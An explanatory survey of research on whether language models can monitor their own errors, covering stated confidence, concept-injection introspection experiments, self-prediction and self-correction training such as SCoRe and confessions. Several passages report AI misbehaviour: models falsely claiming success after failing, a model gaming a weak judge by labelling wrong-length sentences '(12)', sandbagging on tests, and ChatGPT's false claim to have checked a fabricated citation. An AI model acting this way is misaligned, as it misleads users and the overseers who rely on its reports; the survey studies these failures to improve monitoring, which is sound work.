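Kumaran tested this explanation in the four models that did not reason at length before answering. He removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. If the explanation were correct, the remainder should have been noise, but it predicted whether the model would abstain, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It did no better than guessing at predicting whether the answer was correct, with a median AUROC of 0.49.

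In these four models, the part of stated confidence that was independent of the token probabilities carried no detectable information about whether the answers were correct. Independence alone doesn't make a signal useful for monitoring, since a coin toss is also independent of the generator. The result weakens the inference that a separate signal is a useful one, but it doesn't refute the finding that Gemma could flag some of its errors.

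Kumaran's test may not apply to reasoning models. Such a model may settle on its answer while reasoning, before it writes the final answer, in which case the probability of the final token reveals little about the model's uncertainty. In four of the seven comparisons available for reasoning models, stated confidence tracked correctness better than token probabilities did.

Kumaran found a similar pattern with probes trained on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Adding a direction associated with stated confidence to the activations changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran reports that *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a similar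 effect for a direction derived from token probabilities. Models therefore act on internal signals of confidence, whether or not those signals are accurate.

### Confidence reported in the middle of a solution

In the trivia experiments, the models rated complete answers. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) examined whether models notice an error while they are still working on a problem. The models tested were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion weights.

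The models solved maths problems in numbered steps. After each step, they wrote two percentages for their confidence, one that the step was correct and one that everything so far was correct. They made 15,200 attempts. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others, so the errors weren't on problems beyond its ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had the correct solutions but not the percentages, then located the first error in each of 2,017 faulty solutions. In a separate test on 100 faulty solutions that people had already marked, it had found the exact step 85% of the time.

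The models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9% at the step where they first went wrong. The table shows how often confidence fell by at least ten points at that step, and how often it did so at the same position in a correct solution.

| Model | Confidence at the first error | Drop of ten points at the error | Same drop in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
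| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Theron counts every step after a solution's first error as wrong, so later steps are wrong more often. Step number alone therefore separates correct steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.7. When Theron removed this effect by comparing only steps at the same position, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56. Llama's confidence was slightly informative about whether a step was correct, and Phi-4's was not informative at all.

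The models did respond to doubt inserted into their solutions. Theron cut off the faulty solutions after the first error, inserted a stated confidence of either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. Phi-4 reached the right answer in 24.5% of continuations when the stated confidence was 10%, compared with 2.0% when it was 95%. The other three models gained between 3.7 and 10.2 percentage points from the lower confidence. Explicitly stating that the step contained an error worked better still, raising Phi-4's rate to 43.0%.

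But the models also responded to doubt about steps that were correct. When Theron told Llama to re-examine its work whenever its rating was below 50%, and then wrote 10% after a correct step, it reached the right answer in 53.4% of continuations. With 95% written in, it did so in 76.2%. Writing in a low rating therefore helps only if whatever triggers it is right often enough:

required share of correct alarms = loss on right steps ÷ (gain on wrong steps + loss on right steps)

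For Llama without the extra instruction, the gain was 10.2 points and the loss 13.0, so at least 56% of the alarms have to be correct. Across the four models, with and without the instruction, the required share ranged from about 21% to 81%. A model's own percentages can't provide alarms this reliable if they hardly ever fall, and fall nearly as often at correct steps as at incorrect ones.

### When stated confidence points the wrong way

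*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports an even worse result. Four open-weight models tended to state more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one usually got the higher confidence rating.

Their questions probably explain much of this. Besides common facts, they asked about surprising truths, such as the cube-shaped droppings of wombats, and about things that don't exist. Confidence was highest for plausible made-up things, such as a syndrome with an invented name. Most trivia questions have a real answer that a model may or may not remember. For questions about made-up things, the model had to reject the question itself, and if it accepted the false premise, nothing stopped it from answering fluently.

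Mason and Anand also argue that nobody can reliably detect fabrication from a model's text alone, however large the model is. Their first theorem concerns a question that has an answer in one possible world and none in another. One of their examples is what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay, where the study may or may not exist. An honest model would give the right conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε if it exists, and decline to answer with probability at least 1 − ε if it doesn't. But a model that responds to the question alone behaves the same way in both worlds, so both probabilities have to fit into one distribution:

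(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) ≤ 1

This is impossible if ε is below 1/2.

The proof assumes the model is the same in both worlds. But if the study existed, the training text might mention it, and the model would then have different weights. The theorem therefore applies to questions on which training left no usable trace. For those questions, it holds no matter how much of the model an observer can see, because the proof assumes nothing about what the observer sees.

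The second theorem lets the model consult documents, but assumes that it learns from a supervisor with limited resources for checking claims. If verifying a claim takes more resources than the supervisor has, the supervisor must reward the claim equally whether it is true or invented, so these rewards can't teach the model to make the claim only when it is true. This argument is correct, but it leaves out the possibility that the model learns a habit of honesty from claims the supervisor can check and applies it to ones it can't.

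Text can still carry information about fabrication without contradicting either theorem. In a second experiment, Mason and Anand used 100 answerable questions and 100 designed to provoke fabrication. Without checking, the models responded acceptably 75.8% of the time. Checking the 30% of responses whose length made them most suspicious, and replacing any fabrications with a refusal, raised this to 87.6%. Checking a random 30% would have raised it to about 83%.

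A measure based on token probabilities did somewhat better. Mason and Anand calculated the entropy at each token, which is low when the model strongly favours one continuation and high when it spreads its probability over many. Using entropy to choose which responses to check raised the figure to 90.2%. They therefore used the first-order signal to compensate for misleading statements of confidence. But it failed for citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones. A model can assign high probability to the standard form of a citation even when the reference is invented, so this measure might well have failed to flag *Varghese*.

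### Whether the results conflict

All four studies measured how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and their results range from fairly good to worse than guessing.

| Study | Task | When the model rates itself | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Trivia | Straight after a short answer | 0.74 |
| Kumaran | Mostly multiple-choice questions | In a separate step after the answer | 0.51–0.77 |
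| Theron | Steps in maths problems | After each step, while still solving | 0.50–0.56 |
| Mason and Anand | Facts and invented subjects | After the answer | 0.28–0.36 |

Both the first study and Theron's tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference between their results. The model could distinguish many of its wrong trivia answers from its right ones, but it rated its faulty maths steps almost exactly as it rated sound ones.

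Timing may explain some of it. The models Khullar and colleagues tested judged their own code less accurately in the same turn they wrote it, but still did far better than guessing. Gemma also rated its trivia answers in the same response it gave them, so a model doesn't need a separate pass to produce a useful rating.

The task probably matters more. Trivia questions vary in difficulty, and a model can get a respectable AUROC by giving low ratings to obscure questions, without detecting anything wrong with a particular answer. Theron's selection of problems removed much of this variation, so his models had to notice the slip itself. In the trivia study, the probe for the model's verdict was nearly unrelated to a probe for how well the model knew the question's subject, so the verdicts reflected more than difficulty. The study didn't make the same comparison for the stated ratings.

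Theron's models wrote nearly the same high percentage after every step, but their activations or token probabilities might still have changed at the errors. He didn't test either. In Gemma, the activations predicted the verdict much better than the stated rating did, so a written percentage can leave out information that the network contains. A separate monitor might be able to read that information.

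Theron identifies the most useful missing test. An experimenter would remove the percentages from a partial solution, give it to the same model in a new prompt, and ask whether the solution contains an error. If the model found the errors it had missed while writing, developers could improve monitoring by having it check its work in a separate prompt. If it still missed them, the cause would be something that writing and checking have in common.

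## Whether a model can observe its own states, and whether that is distance

A model's activations can contain more information about its answer than the confidence rating it writes down, as Gemma's did. A model that could observe and report these states might therefore monitor its own work better. To test whether models can do this, several teams have changed a model's activations and asked it whether anything had happened.

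### Four conditions

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to show that a model is aware of one of its states. Two of these are that the report is accurate and that it depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, is right, but if it learned that description in training, it would say the same thing whatever was happening inside the network.

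The state must also affect the report through processing inside the network. A model that has been writing strange text may infer that somebody has manipulated it, but anyone reading the same text could infer that too.

Lindsey's last condition is that the network must register the state as a state before reporting it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may naturally begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the stimulation. This report would meet the first three conditions even if nothing in the network had registered a thought about love. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, did not test this condition directly.

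### How much to ask for

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less demanding definition of introspection. A model's report about its internal state is introspective if it is accurate and some causal process links the state to the report.

One of their examples fails even this test. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its writing process, and the description included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not do that, and was probably imitating what human writers say about their work.

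Another of Comșa and Shanahan's examples concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At a low temperature, Gemini estimated that its temperature was low, because its recent replies had been consistent and focused. At a high temperature, it denied having such a setting. Comșa and Shanahan count the low-temperature estimate as a minimal case of introspection, since the setting shaped the text and the text led to the estimate, but Lindsey's third condition excludes it.

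Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare the temperature case to one in which someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and she reads the thermometer when she wakes up. She can tell whether she has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that hunger is different, because other people have to infer it from a person's face, words or physiological measurements. Philosophers call the hungry person's advantage privileged access. Song, Lederman and colleagues require something similar of a model. Its process for learning about its own states must be more reliable than any process available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less.

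The temperature reports don't meet this standard. The team had four models from OpenAI and Google write sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and no better than chance.

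Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection, because everything a network does uses its activations. A model uses its activations to label a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the network represents its own states as well as using them, and they point out that accurate reports can't provide it. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. The rule would often be right, and it would use an internal route, but it wouldn't observe anything in the sense they mean.

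Philosophers disagree about whether models introspect. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that language models may introspect and might even become better at it than people. They reject five objections, including that reinforcement learning distorts what models report about themselves and that models deny having inner experiences. Answering objections shows at most that introspection is possible, so whether any particular model can do it still has to be tested.

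Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, gives three arguments against attributing introspection to language models. Her first is that introspection needs a subject that persists through it, and she finds no evidence of one in current models. She compares a model to the diary of a fictional character, which may read like introspection although the character doesn't exist. Her second is that people who introspect can't be mistaken about whose state it is, whereas a model's report relies on text that could equally support a conclusion about another system. Her third is that definitions like Comșa and Shanahan's include ordinary self-regulation of a kind found in many systems that clearly don't introspect.

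Much of this dispute is about what counts as introspection. A flag that reliably marks wrong answers would be useful even if no subject produced it. For monitoring, it matters more whether a model can answer questions about itself better than another model can, because otherwise a developer gains nothing by asking it. Experiments can partly test Zakharova's second argument, and one of the injection experiments found something close to the confusion she describes.

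### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's method, concept injection, gives the experimenter a known internal state to ask about. A network processes each token in a series of layers, and the experimenter works on one of them:

1. The experimenter records the activations at that layer while the model processes text related to a concept, such as bread, and again while it processes neutral text.
2. Subtracting the second set from the first gives a list of numbers, v, that represents the concept.
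3. The experimenter tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. In some trials, the experimenter adds the list to the model's activations, multiplied by a strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. In the others, the activations stay as they are.

In one trial, Lindsey injected Claude Opus 4.1 with a pattern taken from text in capital letters. The model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its reply, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the injection. It also described the thought as "overly intense", but it may have invented that detail, since nothing in the experiment could confirm it.

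Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. They hardly ever reported an injection when there wasn't one. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed.

### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest models with public weights. At the layer where each did best, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%. These percentages leave out garbled and irrelevant replies, which strong injections often cause. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama had 50, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama, at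 95% confidence.

The models were much worse at naming the thought. At the best layer for naming, Qwen identified the right concept in 13.9% of trials and Llama in 12.9%. These are the figures to compare with Lindsey's 20%, which also required the right name. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

Some of the right names probably didn't come from observation either. Injecting a concept also makes the model more likely to write about it, and in most of these experiments the injection continued while the model replied. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped it just before the reply, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Right names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, perhaps because the injection took time to affect what the model wrote. They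 conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to people who notice something about their own minds and then confabulate the details.

Their control questions weaken the result but don't eliminate it. At many layers, a model with an injected thought answered yes as often when asked about *another* model as when asked about itself. This resembles the error Zakharova describes, in which a real state leads to a report about the wrong system. Even at a layer and injection strength where the models distinguished the two questions, 29% of Qwen's coherent replies reported a feeling of having hands, and 16.3% agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At those settings, Qwen still answered yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any of these control questions.

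### Whether a yes is a report

Injecting a concept into a small model makes it more likely to say yes, whatever the question is. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the effect on the question about injected thoughts had a correlation of 0.999 with the effect on a factual question whose answer was no. A yes from a model of this size is therefore not evidence that it noticed anything.

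Larger models pass this test. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign that they had a general tendency to say yes to plain factual questions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B further by injecting the difference between two concepts, then the same difference with its sign reversed. If detection were just a push towards yes along one direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it. For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually noticed, both injections triggered detection 23.3% of the time.

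Singh and colleagues question whether a model that reports an injection has recognized a change to its activations or only noticed that something is unusual. If every trial contains either an injection or no manipulation, both abilities would produce the same answers. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both noticed injections in the usual test, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered a manipulated prompt as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

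The models may still have observed something despite this result. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might represent a state without knowing where it came from. Lindsey also found that models could copy a sentence correctly while separately reporting a "thought" he had injected into the same words, so they didn't confuse the injection with the text. But the result does mean that a model's yes is evidence only of something irregular, which an ordinary sentence in the prompt may have caused.

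Another popular test has a more basic flaw. In a 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels for sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. The researchers had derived the labels from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with labels that did not match the meaning of the sentences. These labels still corresponded to a direction in the activations, but the models did little better than if they had always given the more common label. In the original test, the models could have succeeded just by judging whether each action was wrong.

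### A default answer of no

Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how Gemma detects an injection. In its later layers, certain features (patterns of activity that researchers can isolate) push the answer towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates other features in earlier layers. These number in the hundreds of thousands, and each responds to particular kinds of disturbance. Together they suppress the features that favour "no", which allows the model to answer "yes".

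To test this, the researchers reset the 200 strongest "no" features to their undisturbed levels in trials with an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the disturbed levels into trials without an injection, Gemma reported one up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept relied mostly on later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that noticing an injection is separate from naming its concept.

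This mechanism is more elaborate than the rule that reacts to activation size, because it pools many signals and responds to disturbances in many directions. But it still works by switching off a default answer when the disturbance is large enough. It is unclear whether that amounts to representing a state, as Lindsey's fourth condition and Singh and colleagues require.

The ability comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After learning to copy example answers, it still could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. It could after the next stage, which trained it to favour the better of two responses. When the researchers trained the earlier version on such pairs, its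 detection rate rose to 14.4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. When they trained it on only the better responses, its detection rate was 13.5 points below its false-alarm rate. The model therefore needed to compare better and worse responses, although the pairs didn't have to be about introspection.

Post-training also seems to suppress this ability. It teaches chat models to refuse some requests, and may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

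Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between what a network contains and what it reports. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. The model could use only what remained from its earlier processing. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so a reader of its answers would have concluded that it noticed nothing.

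The researchers then converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" was close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, but the final layers reduced it again. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect its earlier states, the final probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% without an injection.

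Wording affected the results in ways that are hard to explain. Asking vaguely whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better than describing the injection accurately. The vague question worked best when the prompt also contained meaningless filler text. Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no signal, and whether it says yes depends heavily on how the question is worded.

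Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Under the best prompt, its late-layer activations carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept it was. This result seems to conflict with the finding that models notice injections without knowing their content, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of an injected concept can persist and influence a choice without the model recognising them as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

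### Predicting oneself

Other researchers test, without altering activations, whether a model knows things about itself that an outsider can't learn from its behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical questions. For example, a model might predict whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option when asked about charging customers for software updates. A second model learned to predict the first model's responses from examples of its behaviour.

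The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model could, even when the second was generally stronger. When the researchers modified a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. According to the abstract of *Looking Inward*, self-prediction worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones and on tasks unlike those in training.

Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by simulating itself, computing what it would answer and then describing that answer. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* defends this as a real way to gain self-knowledge, since people learn about their own values by imagining themselves in moral dilemmas. That seems right, but self-simulation gives a monitor no distance from what it monitors. The model has an advantage over the outsider because the same process produces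 both the prediction and the answer. If it has given the wrong date for a treaty and checks by computing what it would answer, it will get the same wrong date.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models without any special training. They used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. A model's own preference is the difference between the log probabilities it assigns to the two sentences:

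Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked each model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

A model's answers may also match its own probabilities best simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore included nearly identical models, such as ones that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. After accounting for similarity, they found that a model's answers had no extra tendency to match its own probabilities. The models' answers and probabilities were both usually right about grammar, but they often disagreed on individual sentence pairs. Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues' result may partly reflect differences between the models compared.

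The studies also asked about different things. Binder and colleagues' models were trained on the task and could succeed by simulating an answer they would have given anyway. Simulation may not have helped Song, Mahowald and Hu's models, because a model doesn't normally work out the probability of a whole sentence to say whether it is grammatical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

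### Access without distance, and distance without access

Even a model with excellent access to its states might fail to catch its mistakes, as one of Lindsey's experiments illustrates. He placed the word "bread" in Claude Opus 4.1's turn, where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model said the word was an accident. When he repeated the trial and also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before the word, the model accepted "bread" as what it had meant to write.

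The model seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had been about to write that word. This is access to a past state, and it is a useful safeguard against text that someone else has put in the model's turn. But the check establishes where the word came from, not whether it was appropriate, and "bread" was equally inappropriate in both trials. When a model misdates a treaty because its training text was wrong, its activations lead to that date just as they would to a correct one. A model that consulted them accurately would find that it had been about to write the date, and would keep it.

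This may also help explain why models catch inserted errors more easily than their own. An inserted (off-policy) error often doesn't fit the activations that precede it, whereas the model's own (on-policy) error comes from them. Detecting that mismatch would help a monitor catch inserted errors but not the model's own. This explanation is tentative because the models in those experiments were mostly much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1, and the inserted errors were often on easier problems.

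A model can catch errors without access to the states that produced them. Gemma caught more of GPT-4o's wrong trivia answers than of its own, although it couldn't access GPT-4o's activations. It needed only the right answers, which it often had.

### From an injected concept to an ordinary mistake

The injection experiments show that some models' reports can depend on an internal change that left no trace in the text. So at least some language models don't rely only on imitating people or reading their own output to describe themselves. This doesn't show that any particular self-description is true, and it doesn't support ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked *Varghese*.

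We can learn much less about mistakes from the injection experiments. An injection makes the activations clash with the text, and the features that detect it in Gemma respond more as the injection gets stronger. A confident false belief need not clash with anything. A model that confidently gives a wrong date reaches it through the same kind of processing that produces right dates elsewhere, so a detector of irregular states would have nothing to detect. A slip or a guess might be different, because if a network partly computes one answer and writes another, the conflict could leave its activations in an unusual state.

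Unusual states also occur without mistakes, as Singh and colleagues' obsessive prompts illustrate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and its activations are detectably unusual for 45 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. If it reported every unusual state without error, it would flag 65 answers, 45 of them correct, and miss 80 of its 100 mistakes. It would be poor at monitoring its mistakes even though it had perfect access to that feature of its states.

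Researchers have studied both how Gemma 3 27B notices injected concepts and how it notices its own mistakes, so it could be used to test whether the two abilities are related. Macar and colleagues found that resetting certain features stops the model from noticing most injections. An experimenter could reset the same features while Gemma judges its own trivia answers. If it then flagged fewer of its errors, with no change in how it treated right answers, the two abilities would share some machinery. If nothing changed, success at detecting injected concepts would be no reason to expect a model to detect its own mistakes.

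## Training a model to watch itself

Most of the models in the experiments so far had no special training in judging their own answers. A developer can provide this training because she often has an answer key or a set of software tests that users lack. If she uses them to reward the model for checking its work well, the model may keep part of that signal in its weights and apply it later, when neither is available.

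That would give self-monitoring some distance. But a trained model may also score better without gaining any distance, because it makes fewer errors or reports errors that it could already detect.

### Why imitating corrections fails

The obvious method is to train a model to imitate examples of good corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems. The model answered each problem and was then told to correct any error, without being told whether there was one.

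To build the examples, the researchers either collected cases in which the model had corrected a wrong answer or paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. The table compares both methods with SCoRe, the method they developed instead. The figures are percentages of all problems.

| Training | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
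| None | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| Imitating successful revisions | 55.4 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 41.2 |
| Imitating paired answers | 52.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 54.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |

The model that imitated successful revisions had no examples of leaving a right answer alone, and it turned more right answers into wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which both answers were right caused the opposite problem for the model trained with the paired-answer method, which no longer corrected any wrong answers.

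Kumar and colleagues found two causes. The examples contained errors the model made before training, and training changes which errors a model makes. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of old errors but worse at correcting its new ones. This resembles the gap between correcting inserted errors and correcting a model's own, except that here the errors came from an earlier version of the same model.

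The other cause is that a model can do well on the training problems without learning to correct its errors, by giving its best answer first and then barely changing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning had this problem too. Although the model practised on its current errors, it soon stopped changing its answers.

### How SCoRe works

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in two stages, with rewards from an answer checker. In the first stage, only the model's second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before training. The model therefore has to learn to revise its first answer instead of getting it right initially.

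The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds α to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and the bonus is zero if both answers are right or both are wrong. The model has no access to the checker when the researchers test it.

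Revision lowered the model's accuracy on the maths problems by 11.2 percentage points before training but raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%.

The programming results are better evidence that SCoRe teaches a model to catch errors. Gemini 1.0 Pro got about the same share of problems wrong on its first attempt with or without the training, but SCoRe raised the share of those errors the model fixed from about 17% to 32%. A model trained to imitate paired answers repaired another model's programs almost as well as the SCoRe model did (59.8% against 60.6%), but it made its own programs worse when it revised them.

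Revision raised accuracy more than further independent attempts did, though some of these repairs might still be lucky second attempts. When Kumar and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per maths problem, using some of them for revision raised accuracy by 10.5 points, while using all of them for fresh answers raised it by 7.4.

### Rewarding the verdict as well as the answer

In SCoRe, the model never states whether its first answer is right. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models to do this in *S²R*. The model writes a solution, then a verdict on it, and keeps trying until it approves one. It first imitates examples built from its own wrong solutions, each followed by a check that finds the mistake. Reinforcement learning then rewards either a correct final solution alone, or every correct solution and every accurate verdict. Both versions use known answers to determine what is correct.

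Ma and colleagues also compared two styles of checking. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the problem again, it flagged 57% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones. When it checked the answer without re-solving the problem, it flagged 68% and 17%. The researchers preferred the second style because they wanted the model to look at a solution from a new perspective rather than repeat the same reasoning.

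But the gap between the two rates grew only from 48 to 51 percentage points, and for another model, Qwen2-7B, it shrank from 58 to 46. The second style seems mainly to make the model more suspicious of every answer, so these figures don't show that its failures became more independent.

Reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate at judging its own answers. The model also corrected more of its wrong answers and changed fewer right ones to wrong. Its score on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after imitation and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning. Most of that increase probably has little to do with self-checking, because training the same model on another model's long solutions raised its score to 80.2%.

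### Reflection that mostly confirms

Developers of reasoning models usually reward correct final answers to problems that a program can check, and let the model work out how to reach them. These models often keep reasoning after they have found an answer, with remarks such as "let me double-check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what this extra reasoning achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another language model to find every point at which a solution reached a possible final answer.

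Over 90% of the reflections between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A model should confirm its answer when the answer is correct, so the 90% figure doesn't by itself show poor monitoring. Kang and colleagues also counted only what happened after the model had given a complete answer. If a model noticed and corrected a mistake halfway through its calculation, that would show up only as a better first answer.

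The researchers then trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after one to six answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longest reflections raised accuracy by 4.05 points more than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and corrections for 0.3. This is partly because the researchers selected solutions that reached the right answer many times and so had few mistakes to correct.

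A separate request to revise can have a larger effect. Zhang's 2026 tests included one of the eight models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On causal reasoning, it corrected 301 of 750 wrong answers (40%) and made 50 of 1,496 right ones wrong (3%). The task was different, and a second pass gives the model more room to reason. But the result suggests that a reasoning model may confirm a wrong answer while finishing its solution, yet still be able to correct it when asked.

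### Whether the model admits a failure

A reward for right answers doesn't determine what a model does when it can't find one. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training 20 times on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned from examples to admit failure, and this training rewarded it only for solving the problem.

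The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Even regrouping the computer's calculations, which changes only the rounding, moved this share from 19% to 85%. In the 20 main runs, the models falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of their failures.

A model can become more or less candid without getting better at detecting errors. When Feng and colleagues inserted a message saying that a checker had rejected the answer, admissions were no more consistent than with a paragraph break alone. Writing the first few words of the admission for the model had a larger effect. A penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour after a failure also made admissions more consistent, but lowered the small models' scores on the task.

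### Confessions

OpenAI directly rewards a model for being honest about its own answers. Manas Joglekar and colleagues introduced the method, called confessions, in 2025, and *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes later results. After the model has answered, a further instruction asks it to report what a good answer should have achieved, whether its answer achieved it, and any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the report only for honesty. The model keeps whatever reward its answer earned, so admitting that it cheated doesn't reduce that reward.

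The model might learn to deceive this judge too. Barak and colleagues argue that the judge can make mistakes as long as it rewards honest reports more often than false ones. If a false report convinces the judge half the time, an honest one needs to convince it only slightly more often. That should be easy when the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

They tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. The judge became worse at spotting failed answers as training went on. Yet the model's reports on its failed answers became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100%, even though the same weak judge scored them.

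Confession training also made models more likely to report failing an objective when they had misbehaved on tests unlike those used in training. Their reports changed little when they hadn't misbehaved, so they had not simply learned to confess every time. Results got worse on one test of deliberate underperformance, mostly in borderline cases where the model admitted to wrong answers but not to its motive.

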